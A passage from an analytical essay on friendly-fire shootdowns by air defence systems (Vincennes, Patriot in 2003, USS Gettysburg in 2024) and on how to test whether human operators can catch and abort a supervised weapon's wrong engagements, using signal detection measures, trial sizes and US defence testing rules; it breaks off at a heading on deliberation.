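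Crew members on another ship, the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, identified the aircraft as an airliner carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged that it was no threat. Their job was easier because they were not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards them. Still, they were in effect a second operator with a separate source of information, and the inquiry's report has no record of anyone passing their judgement to the Vincennes. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

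The tapes also showed that the first official account was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely mainly on the memories of a crew that believed it had shot down a fighter.

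The government announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that a seven-year research project then led to a redesign of the Aegis displays. It is hard to say whether the redesign made such accidents less likely, because they were already rare and few crews since have had to identify an airliner during a gun battle.

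### The Patriot shootings in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system whose computer tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and shows them to the crew as symbols. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The earlier case was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on 22 March. The Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence as their rules allowed. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, but in this account the crew chose to fire after accepting the computer's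 misidentification of the aircraft.

Several safeguards had failed by then. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery couldn't query a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

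Any one of these might have saved the Tornado, and so might waiting. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On the Vincennes, Rogers let the airliner come about ten miles closer than he had planned, but the reports he received in that time only got worse. Waiting helps if better information arrives in the meantime, so it is a poor safeguard for a crew that gets no information from anyone else. If the Tornado had been a missile, the crew might also have died while waiting.

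On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Bode and Watts explain that, in automatic mode, a battery can fire without further human action once its operator has set it to "ready" against a reported threat. According to Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode when headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, and nobody ordered them to fire. If so, this was a failure of supervision in the strict sense, because the crew thought they were only preparing to fire when they had in fact permitted the battery to do so. A display reading "ready: will fire without further orders" might have been enough to stop them.

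#### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

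Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations, it will make about three such errors in three million.

This is why the same record can look excellent or terrible. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were wrong. The second figure matters more to an operator, who judges the targets the computer picks out, not the thousands of aircraft it correctly ignores. Operators who knew that nearly one in five of these targets would be friendly would have had good reason to doubt the computer's "hostile" label. Patriot crews had learned to trust it, because their procedures suited a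 heavy missile attack, in which nearly everything on the screen would have been hostile.

#### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air defences, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted transponder system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already decided whether to fire but had no source of information besides the system.

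To address the aircraft's side of the problem, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all crews check their aircraft's transponder with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every type of transponder failure. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US changed Patriot's rules so that crews needed permission to fire from the Air Force authority controlling the airspace, which can see the wider air picture. But crews have little time to ask when a ballistic missile is approaching. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, judged in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". A compromise would be to require permission only for aircraft, but this would not have protected either jet, because the computer had labelled both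 as missiles.

Better training was the reform that directly addressed an operator's ability to question the computer, but the Army carried it out least. After Patriot's publicised successes in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut crews' training and staffed batteries with less experienced people. The lieutenant who decided to fire on the Tornado was 22 and fresh out of training. Hawley found that crews after 2003 trained for slightly longer, but in much the same way. According to Bode and Watts, the Army's research laboratory tried new methods, but the trials did not go as planned and changed little.

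### The jet shot down over the Red Sea in 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. The carrier's group had been defending itself against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. They also fired a missile at a second returning F/A-18 but missed.

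The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his crew did not help him understand it better or challenge him forcefully enough. The investigation also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group.

This accident resembles the Vincennes shooting more than the Patriot ones, because a captain decided to fire and information that could have stopped him did not change his mind in time. It also shows that redesigning the Aegis displays did not end this type of error. A display cannot make a sailor contradict a captain, so crews have to practise that, preferably with the pilots they might shoot down.

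### Whether automation has emptied the operator's role

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. They see such accidents as part of a long decline in human control. As software has taken over more of the work, they argue, operators have gone from controlling these weapons to watching them. In their view, this role is both minimal and impossibly complex, because operators must step in when the computer fails but lack the time, information and practice to recognise that it has. Several short-range systems in the catalogue can attack a target about six seconds after detecting it.

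The study argues more broadly that militaries have come to accept this as normal. Each software update removed a little more of the operator's work, and nobody decided that a few seconds to veto an attack was enough. A US law from 1987 requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal fire, but Hawley observes that little more than a "warm body" at the console can satisfy it. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets and where it tends to fail, know the situation around it, and be able to question its choices.

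Their cases support this argument unevenly. The table adds the Gettysburg to the accidents they discuss in most detail.

| Aircraft | Who misidentified it | Who fired | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew, despite correct data | The captain | A look at the altitude readout |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | The computer, and the crew believed it | The crew | The missing transponder codes, or a link to headquarters |
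| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The computer | Reportedly the battery, in automatic mode | A clear warning of the mode |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Probably the crew | Unclear | A wider radar picture |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Probably the crew | Probably the crew | Contact with superiors |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | The crew | The captain | A forceful challenge from the crew |

Only the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a clear case of a weapon attacking while its operators failed to stop it. The Tornado shootdown also fits the argument well, since the operators approved what the computer proposed, a textbook case of automation bias. The Vincennes case fits badly. Bode and Watts write that the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but the inquiry found the opposite, as they report elsewhere. They also write that the crew had four minutes between detecting the airliner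 and deciding to fire, but the inquiry found it was about seven.

Two shootdowns of airliners prove little about automation, because it is unclear whether the weapons were operating automatically or manually. In 2014, a Russian-made Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine destroyed a Malaysian airliner, killing 298 people. In 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor missile system destroyed a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176, and an Iranian commander said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts themselves think the crew was probably operating the Tor manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the system's software was unlikely to confuse the two.

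In both of these cases, as in the Tornado case, the crew was isolated. The Buk launcher was working without its usual command vehicle and radar. The Iranian crew had about ten seconds to decide, and tried to reach their superiors for permission but could not get through. All three crews had to judge an aircraft from their own screen, and they would have been just as badly informed with a fully manual weapon.

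Human gunners shot down the wrong aircraft long before computers could classify targets. In July 1943, Allied gunners on Sicily and off its coast shot down 23 of 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers. Human control may have declined over the decades since, but a set of accidents can't show that this made wrong engagements more frequent. That would require comparing the rates of mistakes among similar crews with more and less automation.

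In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He blames the Vincennes shooting on overloaded commanders and says better software for combining the data might have prevented it. The tapes support him on altitude. But Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and Patriot's computer, which did sort aircraft from missiles, got it wrong twice. Software that measures altitude and compares it with the crew's reports would have helped on the Vincennes, but it does not follow that software should decide what the aircraft is. CNAS (2017), the institute that published Hawley's report, attributes the Patriot shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

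Studies of accidents also leave out the engagements that went well, such as the interception of the nine missiles over Iraq and Kuwait, or of the hundreds of Houthi drones and missiles that US warships destroyed from late 2023 onwards. These successes are a strong argument for fast, automated defences, though official counts need checking. In 1991 the US Army credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional inquiry put the figure below 9%.

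Even accurate counts of successes are weak evidence about supervision, because an operator has nothing to correct when the weapon destroys a real missile. The relevant number is how often operators stopped a wrong engagement. A journalist with the Patriot batteries in 2003 described crews looking at false missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real. Some crews must have decided correctly not to fire, but neither Bode and Watts nor the Defense Science Board gives a count, and nobody opens an inquiry when a crew holds fire on a friendly jet.

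## How a monitoring process is tested

A trial can provide a count of wrong engagements, which accident inquiries lack, because the testers decide in advance which engagements are wrong. It should measure both the share of wrong engagements that operators stop in time and the share of right engagements that they stop by mistake. Both measures are needed because operators could get a perfect result on the first by aborting every attack, or on the second by never intervening.

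### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong, such as a broken rule or a mismatch with an outside source, and intervene once they have enough evidence. The paper applies this framework in case studies on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The framework helps testers organise a trial, but it isn't evidence of how well people supervise weapons.

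Signal detection theory combines the two figures into the measure of sensitivity used earlier for tired operators. Its usual symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose an operator stops 90% of wrong engagements and 10% of right ones:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.282 + 1.282 = 2.56

An operator who guessed would score 0. Now suppose that under a heavy workload the same operator stops only 70% of wrong engagements, and still 10% of right ones:

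d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81

The workload has made the operator worse at distinguishing attacks that should be stopped from those that should not. If mistaken stops had also fallen to about 2%, d′, the measure of this sensitivity, would have stayed at about 2.56, and the operator would only have been requiring more evidence before acting. Clearer instructions on when to abort might reduce that kind of reluctance, whereas a loss of sensitivity might be remedied by assigning the operator fewer weapons or improving the display.

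A second measure, the criterion, captures that reluctance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula:

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong engagements stopped) + z(share of right engagements stopped)]

A positive criterion means that the operator is reluctant to stop attacks, and a negative one means that the operator stops them readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both measures to language models that check other models' recommendations. A long record of reasoning might make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer doubt everything, which would shift the criterion and lead to more rejections of correct work. Testers need to make the same distinction for a weapon display that explains its reasons. If the display makes operators abort more attacks of every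 kind, it will look like an improvement when testers count only the wrong attacks that were aborted.

### A chain of four steps

The overall share of wrong engagements stopped doesn't reveal where the failures occur. To find out, testers can split success into steps.

| Step | Illustrative value | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.90 | Whether the operator looked at the engagement |
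| Judge | 0.85 | Whether the operator concluded that it was wrong |
| Act in time | 0.75 | Whether the order came before the deadline |
| Abort works | 0.98 | Whether the weapon broke off |

The chance that every step in the chain succeeds is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.98, or about 56%. The operator therefore fails to stop almost half of the wrong engagements, even though each step succeeds at least 75% of the time. The 0.75 comes from the loitering munition with a 17-second window, and the other values are invented.

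Each value is conditional on success at the step before. The 0.85 is the share of correct judgements among engagements that the operator noticed, and the 0.75 is the share of timely orders among those judged correctly. If testers instead point out each target to the operator and ask whether it is wrong, they will include obscure cases that the operator would not have noticed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Multiplying that result by 0.90, the share noticed, would count the difficulty of those cases twice.

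The chain can also help decide which improvements to fund. A perfect abort mechanism would raise the total only from 56% to 57%. If training halved the spread of response times, as in the earlier example, the third value would rise to 0.91 and the total to 68%. A five-second video delay would reduce the third value to 0.42 and the total to 31%.

The table leaves out cases where an operator knows that an attack is wrong but doesn't dare to stop it or lacks permission. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness among the preconditions for intervening, along with skill, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Testers can find such cases by asking operators afterwards what they thought of each engagement they let through. If a crew had many private doubts but aborted few attacks, it needs different orders or a different captain more than a new screen.

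### What the standard measures miss

Researchers have several ready-made measures of operators' awareness and workload. All are easier to collect than the share of wrong engagements that operators stop, but none can replace it.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation at unexpected moments and blank the screens. Operators then answer questions such as where the nearest friendly aircraft is, what the weapon is tracking and what it will do next. Testers compare the answers with the simulation's record, which reveals mistakes even when operators are confident they are right. In a replay of the Vincennes engagement, a freeze just before the launch would reveal a crew that wrongly believed the airliner was descending.

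SAGAT needs a simulator, and it partly tests memory. An operator who can find an aircraft's altitude at a glance has little reason to memorise it. Operators can also tell from the questions what the testers consider important, so they may start watching for those items.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is quicker than methods that freeze the task to question operators, and it works in a field exercise. After the task, operators rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available (supply) and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). But people can't rate what they don't know they missed, so an operator who was sure that a helicopter was a missile could still give themselves an excellent score.

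Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A single rating at the end of a watch tends to hide two dangerous minutes among four easy hours. A low score isn't necessarily a good result, because an operator who overlooked half of the notices had less to do.

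Reaction time can be measured only when the operator reacts. If 60 of 100 wrong engagements get a response after a median of 8 seconds and the other 40 get none, a report that gives only the median omits the fact that the process failed at least 40% of the time. Reaction time should be measured from the moment an operator could first have recognised the mistake. Measuring from when an alarm sounds leaves out the time an operator needs to notice a problem unprompted.

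Measures such as SAGAT scores are most useful for explaining a bad result. If operators stop few wrong engagements and also do badly on SAGAT questions, the display is a likely cause. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

### Designing a trial

The trial needs real operators, a realistic console and some engagements that are deliberately wrong. In some of these, the software might label a fire engine as a missile launcher. In others, the weapon would select a correct target, but then a bus would pull up beside the target or headquarters would withdraw permission. Testers should vary what makes the engagement wrong, since an operator who is good at spotting mislabelled vehicles may still overlook a message from headquarters.

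Someone has to decide before the trial which engagements count as wrong. An attack on a fire engine is easy to classify, but an attack on a farmer with a rifle is much harder. Commanders and military lawyers could classify the scenarios independently. Testers could then analyse any disputed scenarios separately, so that operators aren't marked down for judgements on which the experts themselves disagree.

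The test also needs long watches with few wrong engagements. In a 20-minute session with five planted mistakes, operators don't have time to get bored or to learn that the weapon is nearly always right. Four-hour watches on consecutive days are closer to real duty. Some should contain no planted mistakes, because if every watch had exactly one, operators could relax after finding it.

Testers should include jamming in the main trial rather than in a separate test of the radio. They should block the video in some engagements, the order to abort in others, and occasionally both. They should also let an opposing team adapt, as a real enemy would. That team might use decoys to set off false alarms for an hour before a mistake the testers have planted, so that the crew no longer trusts the alarm when the mistake occurs.

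Live firing has a small role in testing a monitoring process. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for a mixture of live, virtual and constructive testing. In live tests, real people use real equipment. In virtual tests, real people use simulators, and in constructive tests, the people are simulated too. For a munition, testers can use a simulator to measure safely how well operators notice and judge problems, but testing the abort requires flights with an inert warhead. A machine can send thousands of abort orders without an operator, so this last step is easy to test many times. It should send many of the orders under jamming, because a link that works 98% of the time on a range without jamming may work much less often in combat.

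#### Comparing results with and without the monitor

A success rate alone doesn't show how much a software monitor helps, so testers can have the same crews work through equivalent scenarios with its warnings on and off. Half of the crews should start with the warnings on, so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Testers might find that operators would have caught many of the same mistakes without the monitor, or that operators check less carefully because they know it is there.

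Testers should also run the scenarios without an operator. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including the risks that people introduce by intervening. Suppose one engagement in 200 is wrong, and the operator stops 56% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. In 10,000 engagements, the operator prevents 28 wrong attacks and 995 right ones, or about 35 right ones for each wrong one. That ratio may be acceptable for a munition hunting lorries, but it would be disastrous for a gun defending a ship, whose crew would be safer with an operator who intervened much less.

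### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect score proves little when the trial is small. If operators miss 5% of wrong engagements in the long run, the chance that they catch 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the testers need enough trials, *n*, for such a lucky run to have a chance below 5%:

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ < 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of the events they should catch, a test needs at least 59 events and no misses. To show a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299. If the test allows one miss, the 5% standard requires 93 events, and if it allows two, 124.

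Operators who miss only 2% of wrong engagements, well within the standard, have just a 30% chance of passing the shorter trial, which requires them to catch 59 in a row. With 124 trials and two misses allowed, their chance rises to about 55%. A programme that wants a fair chance of passing therefore has to run a longer trial or supervise much better than the standard requires.

Testing takes a long time when wrong engagements are as rare as in real service. If one engagement in 200 is wrong and there is one engagement every two minutes, 59 wrong engagements take about 393 hours, or 98 four-hour watches, and 299 take nearly 2,000 hours. Planting an average of one wrong engagement per watch would cut these totals to 236 and about 1,200 hours, but wrong engagements would then be more common than in real service.

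Testing more operators gives more information than repeating the test on the same ones. If ten operators each face six wrong engagements, the 60 results aren't independent, because an operator who catches one is more likely to catch the others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person, the 60 results give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. Even if the operators caught all 60, the test could rule out only a miss rate above about 10%.

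Testers also need a separate sample for each operating condition. If a crew catches 59 wrong engagements in daylight with a clear link, that doesn't show how it would perform at night or under jamming. Comparisons can require even larger samples. By the usual standards of statistical power, testers would need about 62 wrong engagements with a software monitor and 62 without it to detect that the monitor raises the catch rate from 70% to 90%. To detect a rise from 85% to 90%, they would need nearly 700 of each.

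Small samples cause a further problem for d′. If an operator stops every wrong engagement, z(1) is infinite and so is d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of successes and one to the number of trials. A perfect 10 out of 10 then counts as 95%, and a perfect 20 out of 20 as 98%. This keeps d′ finite, but if two crews both catch everything, the one with more trials will appear more sensitive.

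### Operators who expect a test

Operators perform better in most trials than they will in service. They pay closer attention because they know that testers are watching, and they arrive rested. They also know that something will go wrong, because trials are designed to include a problem.

Signal detection theory shows how much that last expectation could matter. The best moment to stop an attack depends on how common wrong engagements are and on what each error costs. In simplified form, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is:

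threshold = (right engagements / wrong engagements) × (cost of stopping a right one / cost of missing a wrong one)

Stopping an engagement makes sense once the probability of the evidence if the engagement is wrong, divided by its probability if the engagement is right, reaches the threshold. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2.56 and considers failing to stop a wrong attack 100 times as bad as stopping a right one.

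| What the operator expects | Threshold | Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement in 200 is wrong, as in service | 1.99 | 84% | 6% |
| One engagement in ten is wrong, as in a trial | 0.09 | 99% | 37% |

The operator sees equally well and acts sensibly in both rows. But if a trial report gave only the third column, the navy would expect 99% and get 84%. Real people don't calculate like this, though the simulated baggage search, where people often missed rare targets, is consistent with this result.

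A crew also has less to lose in a trial. If it stops a correct attack in a simulator, it loses a few points, but at sea it may lose the ship. The same crew will therefore hesitate at sea where it would abort at once in a trial. No simulator can fully reproduce that fear, and testers should allow for the difference.

The best way to keep operators from guessing that they are being tested is to hide the test inside ordinary work. During an exercise that lasts weeks, testers can plant a wrong engagement on, say, the ninth day without announcing it. The unit's commander and the range safety officer have to know, and the weapon must be physically unable to fire. Crews will talk, so the surprise probably works only once per unit. Along with how operators handled the planted engagements, testers should always report mistaken aborts, because a sudden rise in them is a sign that the operators had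 guessed.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing of hardware and software against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of procurement route. The Department of Defense counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as causes of failure, so testing only the software would leave out part of what the directive covers. The goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but the directive does not set a numerical threshold.

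A stricter rule applies to weapons that need senior review. Before such a weapon enters service, three officials must verify that its interfaces, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships are also exempt from this check, though the armed services must still test them and certify that operators are trained.

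The manual on operational testing, in force since 9 December 2024, requires testers to evaluate how well users notice when a system behaves unexpectedly and respond so that it does no unintended harm. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. The manual also calls for quantitative assessments of operators' mental and physical state. In its list of measures, however, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, not how busy the operator is.

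Testers must also keep independent test data that developers never see. The rule concerns the AI model, but it would make just as much sense for planted wrong engagements, because a manufacturer that knew the scenarios could tune its alarm to catch exactly those.

The manual sets no minimum share of wrong engagements that operators must stop and no minimum number of trials, so a programme could satisfy it with a dozen easy scenarios. It also excludes reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error), generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test methods mature. The directive would still cover a munition that learned its search tactics by reinforcement, but the manual would give its testers no procedures.

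According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February 2025, and the department completed another guidebook, for autonomous systems, in September (Department of Defense, 2025). Both cover testing during development, before the operational tests that the manual governs.

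#### The position in 2026

The way monitoring is tested may change soon. An update of the directive is overdue, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered standardised methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, a deadline that passed on 3 October. Officials were to submit the methods for review before publishing them "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification, so outsiders may never see all of them. The memorandum also requires the department to bring related policies into line once the new directive is out, so the department will probably revise the testing manual, if it hasn't already.

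Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a hurried update would leave less time for testing. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and how the department would stop enemies from manipulating hastily fielded weapons into causing it. The concern is reasonable because a decent trial takes many hours. Running software tests on more computers shortens them, but testing an operator over a four-hour watch still takes four hours.

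Few test results are public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Neither the directive nor the manual requires the department to publish how operators performed. In 2026 a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive does not require this. Even if the statement is true in practice, it doesn't show how many wrong engagements that operator would stop. The department could publish catch rates and the number of trials behind them without revealing how any weapon works, though it might fear showing an enemy which crews are easiest to overload.

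### Checks after the weapon enters service

A trial covers the targets, weather and enemy tactics that its designers thought of. Once the weapon is in use, logs can show what the designers left out. A useful log records the weapon's mode, the image and label on the operator's screen, every order and when it arrived, and whether the weapon carried it out. Without the screen image, an investigator can't tell whether an operator ignored a bus or was never shown it.

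Reviewers have to sample completed attacks as well as aborted ones, because the worst errors are wrong attacks that nobody stopped. With the figures used above, about one completed attack in 410 would be wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain one or two wrong attacks on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. Reviewers will find more by concentrating on attacks with low confidence scores or very short checks, while keeping a smaller random sample to catch mistakes that looked routine.

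Near misses are a richer source of information than disasters because they are more common and the crew can still explain what happened. An operator who aborted with a second to spare knows what was confusing about the display. Civil aviation has collected such reports since the 1970s, partly by protecting pilots who admit to honest mistakes. If a navy disciplined its operators for late aborts, they would soon stop reporting them. The Senate committee's draft, as described by the Arms Control Association, includes a repository of failures and near misses that would store these reports. The number of reports shouldn't serve as a score, because it may rise when there is more danger or when operators report more honestly.

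Someone also has to review many reports together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer who corrects a single output in real time from the people who watch for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned. For example, an operator can abort an attack on a fire engine, and an analyst who sees eleven such aborts in a month can have the software corrected. If aborts triple, the weapon may be making more mistakes or the operators may have become quicker to abort, and the analyst can tell which only by checking what the targets really were.

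Software updates can affect whether the monitoring still works. Under the directive, changes made after the first operational tests must be tested further to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Each new operating state needs its own tests. If an update changes which state can follow which, for example by letting the weapon switch during an attack from needing the operator's approval to acting unless the operator vetoes it, the department's testing office may require a new test of the whole system. The manual also requires each programme to define in advance what will trigger a retest, and testers to support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one doesn't work as intended.

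These rules focus on the weapon, but an update can improve the software while making operators worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the old version sometimes mistook fire engines for launchers, and crews learned to check for a ladder. The new version makes half as many mistakes, but it mistakes cement mixers for launchers. It passes the technical tests because the abort button still works and the software is more accurate. But the crew is still checking for ladders and may miss the new mistakes. Only a retest with people at the console would reveal this problem.

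A full trial would take 236 hours even for the weaker standard, so running one after every monthly update would be impossible. A military could run a short set of planted mistakes after minor changes and save the long trial for updates that alter what the weapon attacks, how it makes mistakes or what the operator sees. The short set could reveal a large drop in the catch rate, though it couldn't prove that the miss rate is low. A crew whose catch rate had fallen from 90% to 50% would have about one chance in a thousand of catching all ten planted mistakes.

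## Whether the power to intervene amounts to human control

A trial can show that an operator stops 56% of a weapon's wrong engagements, but it can't establish whether a human controls the weapon. The answer depends on what "control" means, which people have disagreed about for more than a decade.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the British organisation Article 36. Under the report's requirements, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and a person must start each attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

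A supervised weapon fails the demand for a positive action, because it attacks without waiting for one. Its defenders can instead appeal to the operator's power to stop it:

1. Human control requires that a person can prevent wrong engagements.
2. An operator who can watch a weapon and abort its attacks can prevent wrong engagements.
3. Therefore, monitoring secures human control.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that control requires the power to prevent wrong engagements. A driving licence requires good eyesight, but good eyesight isn't enough to get one. The argument needs the much stronger claim that this power is enough for control. Some critics of autonomous weapons reject the stronger claim, and some lawyers doubt even the weaker one, at least if the person with this power has to be an operator watching a screen. Having an abort button also doesn't guarantee that an operator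 can prevent wrong engagements.

### A formal power and a usable one

Operators have formal power to stop a weapon if their orders allow it and the controls work. That power is usable if they would normally recognise a wrong engagement and stop it in time, given their actual screen, workload and radio link. Operators who monitor a weapon have the formal power by definition, but only a realistic trial can show whether it is usable.

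Trabucco's article opens with an imagined case in which an operator has the power to intervene but does not control the attack. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It alerts its operators and requests authorisation to strike. With 3 seconds left, the operator is still deliberating over the request. With 1 second left, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die.

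The operator had about 14 seconds to respond. Under the response times assumed for the loitering munition in the earlier example, about 57% of operators would have responded by then, and the rest, like this operator, would not have.

In the story, the public discusses whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement, and argues that people can build human judgement into all three.

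The details of her case support her. The drone requested approval and then treated silence as permission, so the operator had only a veto, though it looked like a power to approve. The designers chose that behaviour before the flight, and their choice mattered more than anything the operator did in those 14 seconds. If the request had instead expired without an answer, the drone would not have fired, however long the operator took.

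Trabucco's account is less helpful on how much control is enough. She calls meaningful human control "a moving target" and declines to say that the three stages together add up to it. A military could therefore point to diligent developers and a careful planner, and still leave the operator with 14 seconds and a misleading screen. She also argues that requiring a person to authorise each attack defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. That may be true of a ship's gun, but a munition that searches a large area by itself has already done most of the crew's work before anyone has to authorise an attack.

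#### Twenty seconds per target

More time to intervene does not necessarily give people more control. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

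The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous, so their account is hard to check, though several described the same practice.

These reports concern target recommendations, not autonomous weapons. Lavender put names on a list, and people ordered and carried out the strikes. With these approvals, a person started every attack, which is not the case with supervised weapons.

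No countdown forced the officer to decide in 20 seconds. If his account is right, he had the formal power to refuse and could have taken longer, but he was working through a long list under pressure to produce targets. The workload examples above also allowed 20 seconds for checking a vehicle on video. That may be long enough for an operator to tell a lorry from a bus, but nobody can establish whether a man belongs to an armed group by glancing at a file.

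#### How much prevention counts as control

The power to intervene can be more or less usable. An operator who stops 56% of wrong engagements has a more usable power than one who stops 10%, but no particular percentage marks where control begins. Requiring 100% would be unreasonable, because crews who choose every target themselves also make mistakes.

A fairer benchmark is how the same crew would perform with a weapon that attacks only on their order. If the supervised weapon hits more wrong targets, the operator's power to abort has not made up for the crew no longer ordering each attack. This comparison would at least make claims of human control testable, but it treats control only as a way to prevent errors, and some people think it is more than that.

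### Sharkey's demand for deliberation

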